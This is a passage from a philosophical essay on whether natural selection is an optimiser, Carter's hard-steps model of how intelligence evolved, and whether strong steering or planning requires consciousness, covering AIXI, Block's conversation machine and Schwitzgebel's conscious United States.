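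Grafen has tried to prove that selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising this quantity. He combines the Price equation with the optimisation programme from economics, which consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximise. He proves that if every individual has the best available trait, then there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available trait would do better, and that the reverse also holds. If individuals do differ in fitness, every gene changes in frequency according to how it varies with fitness. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair and that all individuals face the same problem. They also leave most cases where a trait's value depends on how common it is unsolved.

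Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show where evolution ends up. His main example is the sickle-cell version of a gene. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, people with two have sickle-cell anaemia, and people with none have neither the protection nor the disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that having no copies reduces fitness by 10% and having two reduces it by 80%. The population settles when one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell version. About 79% of people then have no sickle-cell copies, 20% have one and 1% have two. This gives the highest average fitness that the two versions allow, but about four in five people lack the fittest combination, which is one copy of each version.

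If everyone started with exactly one copy, there would be no differences in fitness and no better trait available, so Grafen's conditions would hold. But a quarter of the next generation would have no copies and another quarter would have two. A population can therefore be optimal without being stable, and the reverse is also possible. A population may also never settle if three types beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because each can replace the last indefinitely without lasting improvement.

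The game theorist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the last one. A new mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would move the population on from one of these stops. But such a mutation has to arise, and the environment has to stay the same for long enough. Birch therefore recommends treating maximisation as a hypothesis about particular traits. If a trait is close to the best possible, the conditions for that were probably met, and biologists can look for evidence of them.

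### Genes that cheat

A third candidate is the number of copies a gene leaves, an idea Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). It covers cases that the other two get wrong. An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half its offspring, but some genes reach more than half by disabling the sperm that don't carry them. The t haplotype, a gene complex of this kind in house mice, often gets into 90% or more of a male's offspring, although males with two copies are sterile.

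Suppose a gene gets into 90% of its carriers' eggs and sperm, instead of the usual 50%, but leaves carriers with 40% fewer offspring. Carriers pass the gene to 1.8 times the usual share of their offspring but have only 0.6 times as many offspring. Since 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, the gene spreads by about 8% per generation while it is rare. It eventually takes over the population, and every animal then has 40% fewer offspring than its ancestors did.

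Natural selection doesn't maximise even the number of copies in the long run. In 1967, Hamilton considered a Y chromosome that gets into all of a male's sperm. The male would have only sons, and each would carry his Y, so this version would leave twice as many copies as an ordinary one. If it started in one male in a thousand, it would be in about half of all males after ten generations and 97% after fifteen. Only about 1.5% of that generation's offspring would be female. The population would soon die out, along with every copy of the chromosome.

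Some scientists have suggested that selection has favoured a biosphere that keeps itself habitable. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues review this idea in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (2025). One version holds that many early lineages of life competed, and that ours won partly because it recycled scarce nutrients. Hermida and Okasha object that there is only one biosphere, so selection has no population to act on. Any competition between early lineages also came before the stabilising cycles it is supposed to explain.

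None of these quantities always goes up, but in each example, whichever variant leaves more copies than its rivals under current conditions becomes more common. This is a local target, and it can move as the population changes. Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system requires a fixed target, so it fits selection best over periods when conditions stay much the same.

### Is selection only an observation?

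Some people in online forums argue that selection doesn't steer at all. Molecules react and animals hunt, they say, but nothing called "evolution" acts on them. On this view, evolution is a kind of selection bias, and living things look well designed because badly designed ones have died out. They ask what evolution is supposed to have optimised, since nobody believes that ants were the goal, even though there are perhaps 20 quadrillion of them, compared with about 8 billion humans and more than 30 billion chickens.

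Comparing species is the wrong test, because selection mainly acts on variants within a population. The argument would also rule out most of science. Gravity doesn't aim to make stars, but it is still true and useful to know that gravity turns clouds of hydrogen into stars.

The comparison with selection bias also fails because natural selection changes what exists later, not just what an observer sees. Looking only at winning lottery tickets doesn't make next week's tickets more likely to win. But if only the birds with deep beaks survive a drought, and beak depth is inherited, the next generation hatches with deeper beaks. This counts as steering because steering only requires a change in the odds.

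### Goals and reasons that nobody has in mind

In *Upper-directed Systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea calls a system goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour shows persistence, the ability to return to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the ability to find that course from different starting points. He thinks such systems share a structure in which something larger surrounds and guides them. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient much larger than itself.

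McShea counts evolution among these systems. If mice live on pale sand where owls easily spot dark ones, a dark population will tend to become paler, whichever of several genes for pale fur it happens to have. If a flood kills most of the pale mice, the population will tend to become paler again. The sand and the owls guide this change, so if lava covers the sand, the mice will start to evolve towards dark fur instead. On this account, selection has goals without having a mind, but its surroundings supply those goals and can change them.

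Daniel Dennett goes further and says that evolution produces reasons. A newly hatched cuckoo has a good reason to push the other eggs out of the nest, because it will get more food, but neither the chick nor any of its ancestors has known the reason. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explained what animals did long before anyone could state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry similarly holds that Darwin's theory allows a purely causal account of purpose, although the account depends on a sound concept of fitness.

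Dennett's word "reason" captures the fact that you can predict the chick's behaviour by asking what would benefit it, much as you could if the chick had thought about it. You could object that he has only described a cause. Chicks that cleared the nest left more descendants, and calling this a reason adds nothing to the biology. Either way, nothing in the process represents the benefit, so these reasons don't amount to cognition.

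### Selecting for one of two linked traits

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every ancestor's heart that pumped also thumped, so both traits spread together. Biologists say that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini deny that natural selection can make this distinction. A breeder can select for one of two linked traits by having it in mind, but natural selection has no mind. It also can't respond to what would have happened if the traits had occurred separately, because they never did. They argue that only general laws about which traits win could justify the distinction, and that there are no such laws.

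The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a toy that helps to answer them. It contains balls of several sizes, and a series of sieves lets only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, so every ball at the bottom is both small and green. But the balls got there because they were small, and a small red ball would have got through too. That depends only on the size of the holes, so the toy doesn't need a mind or any information about red balls.

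Sober and other critics of the book, including Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, replied that "selection for" is a claim about causes. Hearts were selected for pumping because the pumping, rather than the thumping noise, kept animals alive. Biologists can check such claims by separating the traits, for instance with an artificial heart that pumps quietly.

The objection still has some force where two descriptions of what selection favoured can't be separated. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and nearly all of those in its pond are flies. If "catching flies" and "catching small dark moving things" covered the same events throughout the frog's history, there may be no answer as to which one selection favoured. This is a problem for theories that use evolution to decide what a frog's brain states mean. It isn't much of a problem for the claim that selection steers, because the same frogs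 succeed under both descriptions.

### The planets where nobody is looking

Selection bias matters when people judge the power of evolution by the fact that it produced human intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. It compares the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, anyone considering the argument lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

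In the second case, our existence would be the result of about 3,300 bits of luck, but it would look the same to us. We would be much like the user of a reset machine, who sees only the run that succeeded, except that the failures would be real planets with nobody on them.

Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and ten people are created if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because only 1% of the larger group would be in those rooms. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities with more observers, which exactly cancels the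 first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

The second rule makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. But Shulman and Bostrom note that under this rule, anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many such observers must become certain that there are. If you use the first rule alone and count only evolved intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence about how hard we were to produce.

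Other evidence is less affected. Observers don't need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth suggests that it evolves fairly easily. The same goes for abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. This makes it unlikely that the route from simple nervous systems to clever animals needed an extraordinary accident, but it doesn't rule out luck in something all these animals inherited, such as nerve cells.

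Laboratory experiments avoid the problem. Nobody's existence depended on whether Lenski's bacteria would evolve to eat citrate again, and the researchers counted both the failed and the successful replays.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to infer how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and Carter took the Sun's useful lifetime to be 10 billion years. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long. If it typically took much less time, we should have expected to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than a star's useful lifetime. On the rare planets where intelligence does evolve, it has to do so before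 that lifetime ends, so it looks as if it took a few billion years.

He blamed a small number of "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. Shulman and Bostrom explain the timing of these steps with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People try to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but each person has only one hour, and you hear only about those who open all five. For those people, the two easy locks take about as long as usual. The other three take roughly a quarter of an hour each, and would even if one of them normally took a million years. You can therefore infer from the times how many hard locks there were, but not how hard they were.

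The mathematics is short. The chance of completing one hard step by time t is roughly proportional to t, and the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to tⁿ. On a planet that stays habitable for a time T and completes them all, the chance of having finished by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

and the average finishing time is nT/(n + 1). With one step, that is halfway through, which is close to Carter's figures. But later models suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, so humans arrived about 80% of the way through. That is the average for four steps. With seven, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished so early. Carter himself later revised his estimate upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), which also considers whether the origin of life was one of the steps.

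If the model is right, luck could have helped enormously with a few steps, but ordinary selection had to make thousands of other improvements at its usual speed. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They also mention a kind of luck that couldn't be detected from the timing. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can never support high intelligence and that crowds out better ones. The planets that got a better form would still have normal-looking histories.

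### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that the evolution of intelligent life may not have required any improbable "hard steps". They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The main evidence that these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

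Another possible explanation is that some innovations happened several times, but all except one of the lineages died out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, they would probably have left no trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have taken all the available space, or destroyed the conditions it arose in. Life probably began without oxygen, for example, and later organisms filled the air with it.

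Mills and colleagues also offer a different reason for our late arrival. People can't live permanently where there is less than about 53% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably exceeded that level for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. On this view, humans arrived soon after the planet became fit for them. Mills and colleagues present this as an alternative to the hard steps that scientists can test, not as a disproof of them.

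Their explanation works only if the rise of oxygen was predictable. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a hard step, everything after it had to wait for a stroke of luck. Watson (2025) defends the model on roughly these grounds in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, but accepts that the planet changed slowly. He adds about 1.5 billion years of delays in which no further step could occur, which cuts the best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. One of them is the appearance of humans, and he thinks the others were probably photosynthesis and complex cells.

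The timing of photosynthesis may have mattered too. Donoghue and colleagues describe a model by Horne and others in which the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer oxygen takes to build up, because early photosynthesisers lock phosphorus that later ones need into the sea bed. In some runs with early photosynthesis, the atmosphere never fills with oxygen.

Telescope observations may eventually settle part of the argument. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly not find a biosphere that produces one. Oxygen alone wouldn't prove that a planet has life, because sunlight can split water, leaving oxygen behind when the hydrogen escapes into space. Finding methane as well would be much better evidence, since the two gases destroy each other and would not persist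 together unless something kept replacing them.

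## From mindless optimisers to the claim that steering does not need consciousness

However much luck went into the history of life, hardly anybody thinks that natural selection felt anything while it shaped the eye. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this as evidence about minds in general. They don't number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

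1. Some process steers strongly, making very unlikely outcomes much likelier.
2. That process has no conscious experience.
3. Therefore, strong steering does not require consciousness.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because one exception refutes a general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that a very capable reasoner probably need not be conscious either, but this claim needs more support. Natural selection doesn't reason, so it could steer without experience even if everything that reasons well has experiences.

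### Four meanings of "possible"

Someone who says that mindless steering is possible may mean only that it is conceivable, meaning that it can be described without contradiction. They may mean that the laws of physics allow it, or that something could do it with the time, energy and material actually available. Or they may mean that it is likely, and that most things that steer well will turn out to have no experiences.

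An outcome can be physically possible but too unlikely for anyone to wait for it. For example, all thousand of Ashby's wheels could show the letter A on the first spin, but spinning them all again and again until that happened would almost certainly take too long.

Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves that nobody could build a reset machine, so it supports only the weakest claim. It refutes the view that steering requires consciousness by definition, as being a widow requires having been married, but not the view that only conscious things can steer well in our universe.

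Natural selection supports a stronger conclusion because it exists. It made wings and immune systems with one planet and a few billion years, so such steering is possible without a mind and with limited resources. But Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "far weaker and more limited optimizer", and it can't pursue a target someone chooses or build anything that is useless until finished. Life on Earth, for example, reached the Moon only after selection had produced animals that could plan the trip.

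Even together, the two examples therefore don't show that a powerful optimiser is likely to lack experience, because the powerful one is impossible and the real one is weak.

### Deep Blue and AIXI

Deep Blue, the chess computer, gives some support to the claim that steering does not need consciousness. It was a real machine with limited time and computing power, and it planned its moves, presumably without feeling anything. But it dealt only with positions on a chessboard, and people had given it the rules.

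AIXI, the ideal reasoner that Marcus Hutter defined, has no such limits. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. It considers every computer program that could have generated what it has observed so far, and gives each a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. It then works out how much reward each action would bring under each program, up to a fixed end time, and takes the action with the highest weighted total.

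Suppose only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. Pressing the left button earns 1 point under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, so it scores 8. Pressing the right button earns nothing under the shorter program and 5 points under the longer one, so it scores 5, and AIXI presses left. If the right button earned 10 points under the longer program, AIXI would press that instead. The real calculation includes infinitely many programs and assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step, but it uses the same kinds of operation.

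Nothing in this procedure obviously requires conscious experience. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that if planning in the real world does require consciousness, the reason must be something the AIXI equation leaves out. The equation leaves out a great deal. They say AIXI needs infinite computation and "a perfectly safe place to put it". Unlike every real reasoner, it never has to decide what is worth thinking about or look after the machine it runs on.

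Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the conscious observers that AIXI's programs might contain, because those observers don't do the steering. That is true of AIXI's choices, but less clearly true of its predictions. If AIXI played chess against a grandmaster, some of its programs would contain a grandmaster thinking about the position, and AIXI would use the move that this simulated grandmaster chose to predict its opponent's move. If people inside programs can be conscious, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, some of AIXI's predictions would then be produced by conscious thought.

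### From steering to reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares compare thinking with sneezing to argue that steering does not need consciousness. You could in principle build a body without a brain and send its muscles the signals that cause a sneeze. It would make the same movements but feel nothing, so whatever produces the feeling must be extra machinery. They think the same holds for thoughts, since calculators do arithmetic and chess programs play chess without feeling what a mathematician or grandmaster feels.

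The comparison is weaker for thoughts than for sneezes. The muscles that expel the air are outside the brain, so it is easy to see how they could work without the feeling. A calculator can add without experience, but that doesn't show that your adding and your experience of adding use separate parts of your brain, because in you they could be the same activity.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need steering and consciousness to be separate in people, because they argue that very different structures can do the same job. Fireflies make light with their own enzymes, while deep-sea anglerfish host glowing bacteria. A robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. Likewise, consciousness may be how people do certain kinds of thinking, but not the only way to do them.

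Self-modelling is probably the hardest case for this argument. Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that any superintelligence would have to be extremely good at modelling itself, including its own computations and the effects of its behaviour. Natural selection, the reset machine and Deep Blue don't address this case, because none of them has much of a self-model. If rich self-modelling produces consciousness, all three examples could be sound and still not show that a superintelligence could steer outcomes without being conscious.

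Yudkowsky and Soares call their view a best guess. They also note that companies train AI systems to predict people, and that this training could reproduce some of the machinery of human consciousness whether or not the systems need it.

### What theories of consciousness imply

No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and some have surprising implications about what is conscious, so the claim that natural selection is unconscious needs defending, however obvious it may seem. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. This information is measured by Φ (phi). According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), under the theory, only systems with feedback loops can be conscious, because information that flows in one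 direction never becomes integrated.

There are two ways to build a device that reports whether it has received an odd number of pulses. One uses a single switch that remembers its position and flips at each pulse. The other uses a row of gates, one for each pulse, in which each gate passes its result to the next. Both give the same answers, but the row has no feedback, so its Φ is zero. It also needs more components as the number of pulses grows. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a similar pair of systems that Tononi and Christof Koch use, in which the version with zero Φ also has more components.

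This supports the argument more strongly than natural selection does. If the theory is right, two systems can steer equally well while only one has experiences. But the one without experiences may need many more parts, so it may not be practical.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to ordinary computers and argues that a computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure between them, whatever software it ran. If so, Deep Blue would have been no more conscious simulating Kasparov's brain than playing chess. The simulated observers inside AIXI's programs wouldn't be conscious either, which would remove one oddity of that example. But under the theory, a silicon machine with the same causal structure as a brain would be conscious.

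Other theories make consciousness depend on how a system processes information, not on its physical wiring. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists several that can be read this way, including global workspace theory, on which a mind makes some information available to all its specialised parts at once, and higher-order theories, on which a mind represents its own mental states. Natural selection seems to do neither, since a mutation in one mouse isn't available to the rest of the population and no gene represents how the population is doing.

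Deep Blue is a less clear case under this approach, because you would have to examine its program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sketches a version of integrated information theory that measures integration in the abstract machine and ignores the hardware, which would make the software matter again. But none of these theories treats the size of a system's effects as a sign of consciousness.

Panpsychists think that everything, or nearly everything, has some experience. If they are right, premise 2 is false of natural selection, the reset machine and a bottle cap. Tononi's theory comes close to this view. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) that Tononi grants a light sensor one bit of consciousness.

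The argument still works in a slightly different form if everything is conscious. Strong steering would then require consciousness only in the sense that it requires existing, so the useful question is whether stronger steering needs more or richer experience. A reset machine set to wait for a 30-bit outcome is the same device as one set to wait for a 10-bit outcome. The 30-bit outcome is about a million times less likely, but whatever faint experience the machine has would hardly change with the setting.

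### Could a country be conscious?

Schwitzgebel's main target is materialism, the view that you are conscious because the matter you are made of is organised in the right way. He begins with two imaginary alien species. The "supersquids" of Sirius have nerves that communicate by light, so they can detach their limbs and send them off to hunt with parts of the brain still inside. The "antheads" of Antares look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. If you met them, you would probably accept both species as conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that you would then have no good reason to insist that a conscious being must be in one piece, or that its parts can't be animals.

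He then looks at the United States as a planet-sized alien might. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes about 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what those cells detect counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. He doesn't think the number of connections is enough for consciousness, but the country also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example through the census. He says a materialist who thinks that rabbits are conscious should take seriously the possibility that the United States is conscious too.

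Schwitzgebel announced the draft in *New Paper in Draft* (2012) and left open how to respond to this. You could accept that the country is conscious, give up materialism, find a good reason to treat countries differently, or lose confidence in this way of doing metaphysics.

Schwitzgebel's criteria for consciousness are generous enough that a country might meet them, but they don't make a strong case for conscious evolution. Populations do respond to their surroundings, and sex passes information between lineages. The extreme slowness of natural selection wouldn't rule it out for Schwitzgebel, who thinks an alien whose thoughts took hours to cross its brain could still be conscious. But no part of a population gathers information about the whole and uses it to decide what the whole will do, as a country can with a census.

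Yudkowsky and Soares list the stock market beside Deep Blue as something that predicts well without awareness, but it is a less clear example, because it exchanges information quickly and traders respond to indices that track it. David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a group may lack consciousness if its abilities come mainly from its clever members and only slightly from the relations between them. That might rule out consciousness in the stock market, but not in Gode and Sunder's market of random traders, whose efficiency came almost entirely from the rules.

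Tononi excludes groups in another way, by holding that when one integrated system sits inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. A mouse's brain presumably integrates more than a population of mice does, so only the mouse would be conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a big enough election with enough questions on the ballot could integrate more information than any voter's brain. Under Tononi's rule, every voter would then lose consciousness at once, perhaps when a single extra postal vote arrived, and nobody would behave any differently.

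*How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), by François Kammerer, proposes a different principle for denying that countries are conscious. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seems ad hoc and that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that companies and courts are agents. They have goals, hold beliefs and act on them, and they can be aware of facts in the sense that an investigating agency is aware of evidence. But he thinks they probably have no experiences if integrated information theory is right. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, replies that a group could in principle be integrated enough to have experiences. Anyone who believes this must explain how the experiences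 of many people could combine into one, a problem panpsychists also face.

List's paper also gives a reason to be careful with intuition, which Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to for both markets and Deep Blue. In one study he cites, people were much less willing to say that groups have feelings than that they have intentions. Another found that the intuition that groups have no experiences depends partly on culture. Natural selection is therefore a safer example than the stock market, because the case that it has no experiences doesn't rest on intuition alone.

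### Conscious parts

A process that has no experiences as a whole may still work partly through conscious creatures. A peacock's tail exists partly because peahens prefer it. If a peahen feels that preference, feelings are among the causes of the tail, even though natural selection has no feelings. Similarly, hunger and fear probably affect which animals survive. So premise 2 can be true of natural selection even if some of what selection produces depends on consciousness.

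Examples without animals avoid this problem. Photosynthesis evolved long before anything had a brain. In Keefe and Szostak's experiment, proteins either bound ATP or washed through the column, and neither the proteins nor the column had preferences. People built the column, but they didn't judge the proteins one by one. These results were very unlikely to arise by chance, so selection can steer outcomes without conscious parts.

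The stock market doesn't pass this test. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers to buy and sell, but the offers come from participants who aren't themselves markets. Random traders can allocate goods well when each already has a cost or value to work from. But to predict how a company will do, somebody has to find out about it, and for most of the market's history that meant people reading accounts and thinking about them. Even if the market feels nothing, its predictions may still depend on somebody who does.

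The reset machine can also select runs in which conscious people help. If you ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, the most likely successful run may be one in which a firefighter decides to go in and carries her out. In a town of unconscious robots that couldn't make such decisions, the same wish might take far more resets. This doesn't affect the coin example, where nobody has to decide anything.

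### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that has much in common with the reset machine. He wanted to refute the idea that anything able to hold a sensible conversation must be intelligent. A huge team would list every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and the machine would store the list. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When you type again, it looks for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

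This machine could answer whatever you typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He was writing about intelligence rather than experience, but the method is the same. He describes something that performs well, then shows that its inner workings are too simple for the quality its performance suggests.

Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences an hour, so the list for a one-hour conversation would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Storing only one reply to each thing the other person might say would shorten it. If half of the 100 sentences are theirs, about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches would remain, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

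A reset machine could hold the same conversation with no list. It would type random sentences and reset unless the judge ended up believing that it was a person. Suppose that one meaningful sentence in a million would do as a reply at any given point. The machine would then need about 10³⁰⁰ runs, on average, to produce fifty suitable replies in a row. That is far fewer than 10⁷⁵⁰, because the reset machine has to find replies only to what the judge actually says, while Block's machine must store replies to everything the judge might say. Even so, neither machine is feasible, because Block's would need too much storage and the reset machine too many retries.

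Block says that the only intelligence in his machine's replies is that of the people who wrote the list. But he adds that an identical machine made by a cosmic accident would be just as stupid, because its processing would be just as simple. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects this and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

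In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky asks where such a table could have come from. If somebody calculated it from a model of a human brain, the replies come from conscious thought, and the table passes them on like a telephone. If a device was designed to pick a human-like table out of a vast bin of random ones, he writes that the device is "probably conscious". If the table came out of the bin by luck, he thinks it wouldn't be conscious.

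This seems to conflict with his later example of a reset machine. He says the machine has no cognition, but it could draw tables from the bin until it got a human-like one. The answer may depend on how the machine recognises success. It is most clearly mindless when its target is easy to recognise, such as a coin landing heads, which a light sensor can detect. Recognising a table that talks like a person would require a very sophisticated test, or a human judge whose understanding would then be part of the steering.

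### Counting the cost

People usually reply to examples like these that ability means little unless you count the resources it uses. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avert an "exponential explosion of search", in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block's machine doesn't avert this explosion. Daniel Dennett therefore favoured defining a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without such an explosion.

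Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also finds the new condition unclear. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may fail, since our brains may only delay it for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might pass.

Natural selection also delays the combinatorial explosion, by keeping partial successes. If you count the resources each process needs, the reset machine and Block's machine have almost no practical ability, while natural selection still has a good deal. The reply therefore rules out the most powerful example but not natural selection, which is the real one.

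Considering how much computation a system needs doesn't by itself show that the system must have a mind. Block imagines a robot that behaves exactly like you because its computer calculates the paths of all the particles in your body. The computer solves the same equations over and over, so an hour's conversation takes about sixty times as much work as a minute's, rather than exponentially more. Block thinks that such a robot would only be calculating what you would do, not thinking, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. Someone who believes that the right computation is enough for consciousness could reply that the robot's computer contains a conscious copy of you.

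### Building an optimiser that isn't a person

Yudkowsky was already interested in powerful optimisers that have no experiences when he published *Nonsentient Optimizers* on 27 December 2008. He wanted to build an AI that people could know wasn't conscious, and whose models of human beings weren't conscious either, so that no minds would be trapped inside it. He gives reasons to hope this can be done, but no proof.

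His follow-up, *Can't Unbirth a Child*, explains why he would rather start with a machine that has no experiences. He imagines a conscious AI that creates trillions of others, all peaceful people who want above all to make giant cheesecakes, and who then ask for the vote. Refusing would be unjust, but agreeing would give them most of the future. He also argues that "what you make nonsentient, can always be made sentient later", while nobody has the right to undo a person.

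The numbered argument is not enough to support that plan, because it shows at most that some strong optimisers have no experiences. Somebody building such an optimiser would need to know which designs lack experiences, and natural selection doesn't show how to design a machine that plans.

One commenter on *Nonsentient Optimizers* took the opposite view, that sentience comes from being a powerful optimiser. If power means how far a process beats chance, measured in bits, this implies that natural selection is sentient, which few people would accept. The view is more plausible if power means getting results quickly, in unfamiliar situations and with few resources, because natural selection is poor at this and animals with brains are much better.

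## What consciousness might add when resources are limited

A rat that falls sick after eating a new food can learn from that one meal to avoid it. Natural selection could produce the same aversion, but only over many generations and after many rats had died. The rat is also a product of selection, and it learns, predicts and probably feels its sickness. This suggests a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that accepts everything they say about blind processes. Natural selection steers outcomes without consciousness, but wastefully. Perhaps anything that has to steer well with little time or energy and few second chances must be conscious.

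A world model saves trials, because an animal that can foresee a fall can avoid it without having to fall first. But Deep Blue had a model of the chessboard and presumably felt nothing, so the usefulness of prediction doesn't show that feeling is useful too. Prediction and feeling evolved together in animals, which makes it hard to tell what feeling contributed.

### Three readings of the same history

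Selection may have favoured consciousness because it does something useful. It could instead be a by-product of some other useful trait, as the heart's thump is a by-product of pumping. Or it may do something useful in animals, but something that other mechanisms could do with similar resources.

The first and last of these can both be true. Selection shaped birds' wing feathers for flight, yet bats fly without feathers. The efficiency reply therefore works only if consciousness is useful and also has no substitute that uses few resources.

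In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) introduce a collection of papers by 28 scholars on what consciousness might be for. They point out that selection can act only on what changes behaviour, so if selection favoured experience, experience must affect what animals do. Some contributors think it helps animals learn for the future, some think it helps them choose between competing needs in the moment, and others think it assembles recent events into a coherent present. Fitch and colleagues expect many of these proposals to be right about different aspects of consciousness. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, Joseph LeDoux (2025) similarly divides human consciousness into three kinds, each of which may have its own function.

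In *Consciousness at sea*, from the same collection, Mikhalevich (2025) warns against assuming that consciousness has a use. Biologists reasonably suspect that a complex and resource-intensive trait does something, since it would be unlikely to last otherwise. But nobody has independent evidence that consciousness is complex or resource-intensive, and people may think it is because they value their own.

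Her main example is valence, the goodness or badness of a mental state. An animal that is hungry, thirsty and close to a predator has to compare three different needs. If its brain scores eating at 3, drinking at 5 and hiding at 9, it hides. Such a scale is useful, but theories disagree about whether it has to be felt. Some hold that valence is always conscious. Others hold that the brain can represent how good or bad something is without any feeling, in which case selection could have favoured the scale and produced the feeling as a by-product.

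The philosopher Walter Veit's theory is very close to the efficiency reply. During the Cambrian explosion, about 540 to 520 million years ago, many animals evolved more complex bodies and could do more things, so they faced harder choices. Veit thinks that felt pleasure and pain gave them a common currency for choosing. He accepts that an unconscious mechanism could also have done this, but holds that the conscious one was more efficient and probably easier to achieve. De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, object that he gives no evidence for this comparison. They argue that plausible stories about why consciousness evolved are too easy to invent, and that the main evidence must come from people and animals alive today.

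### What evidence would separate them

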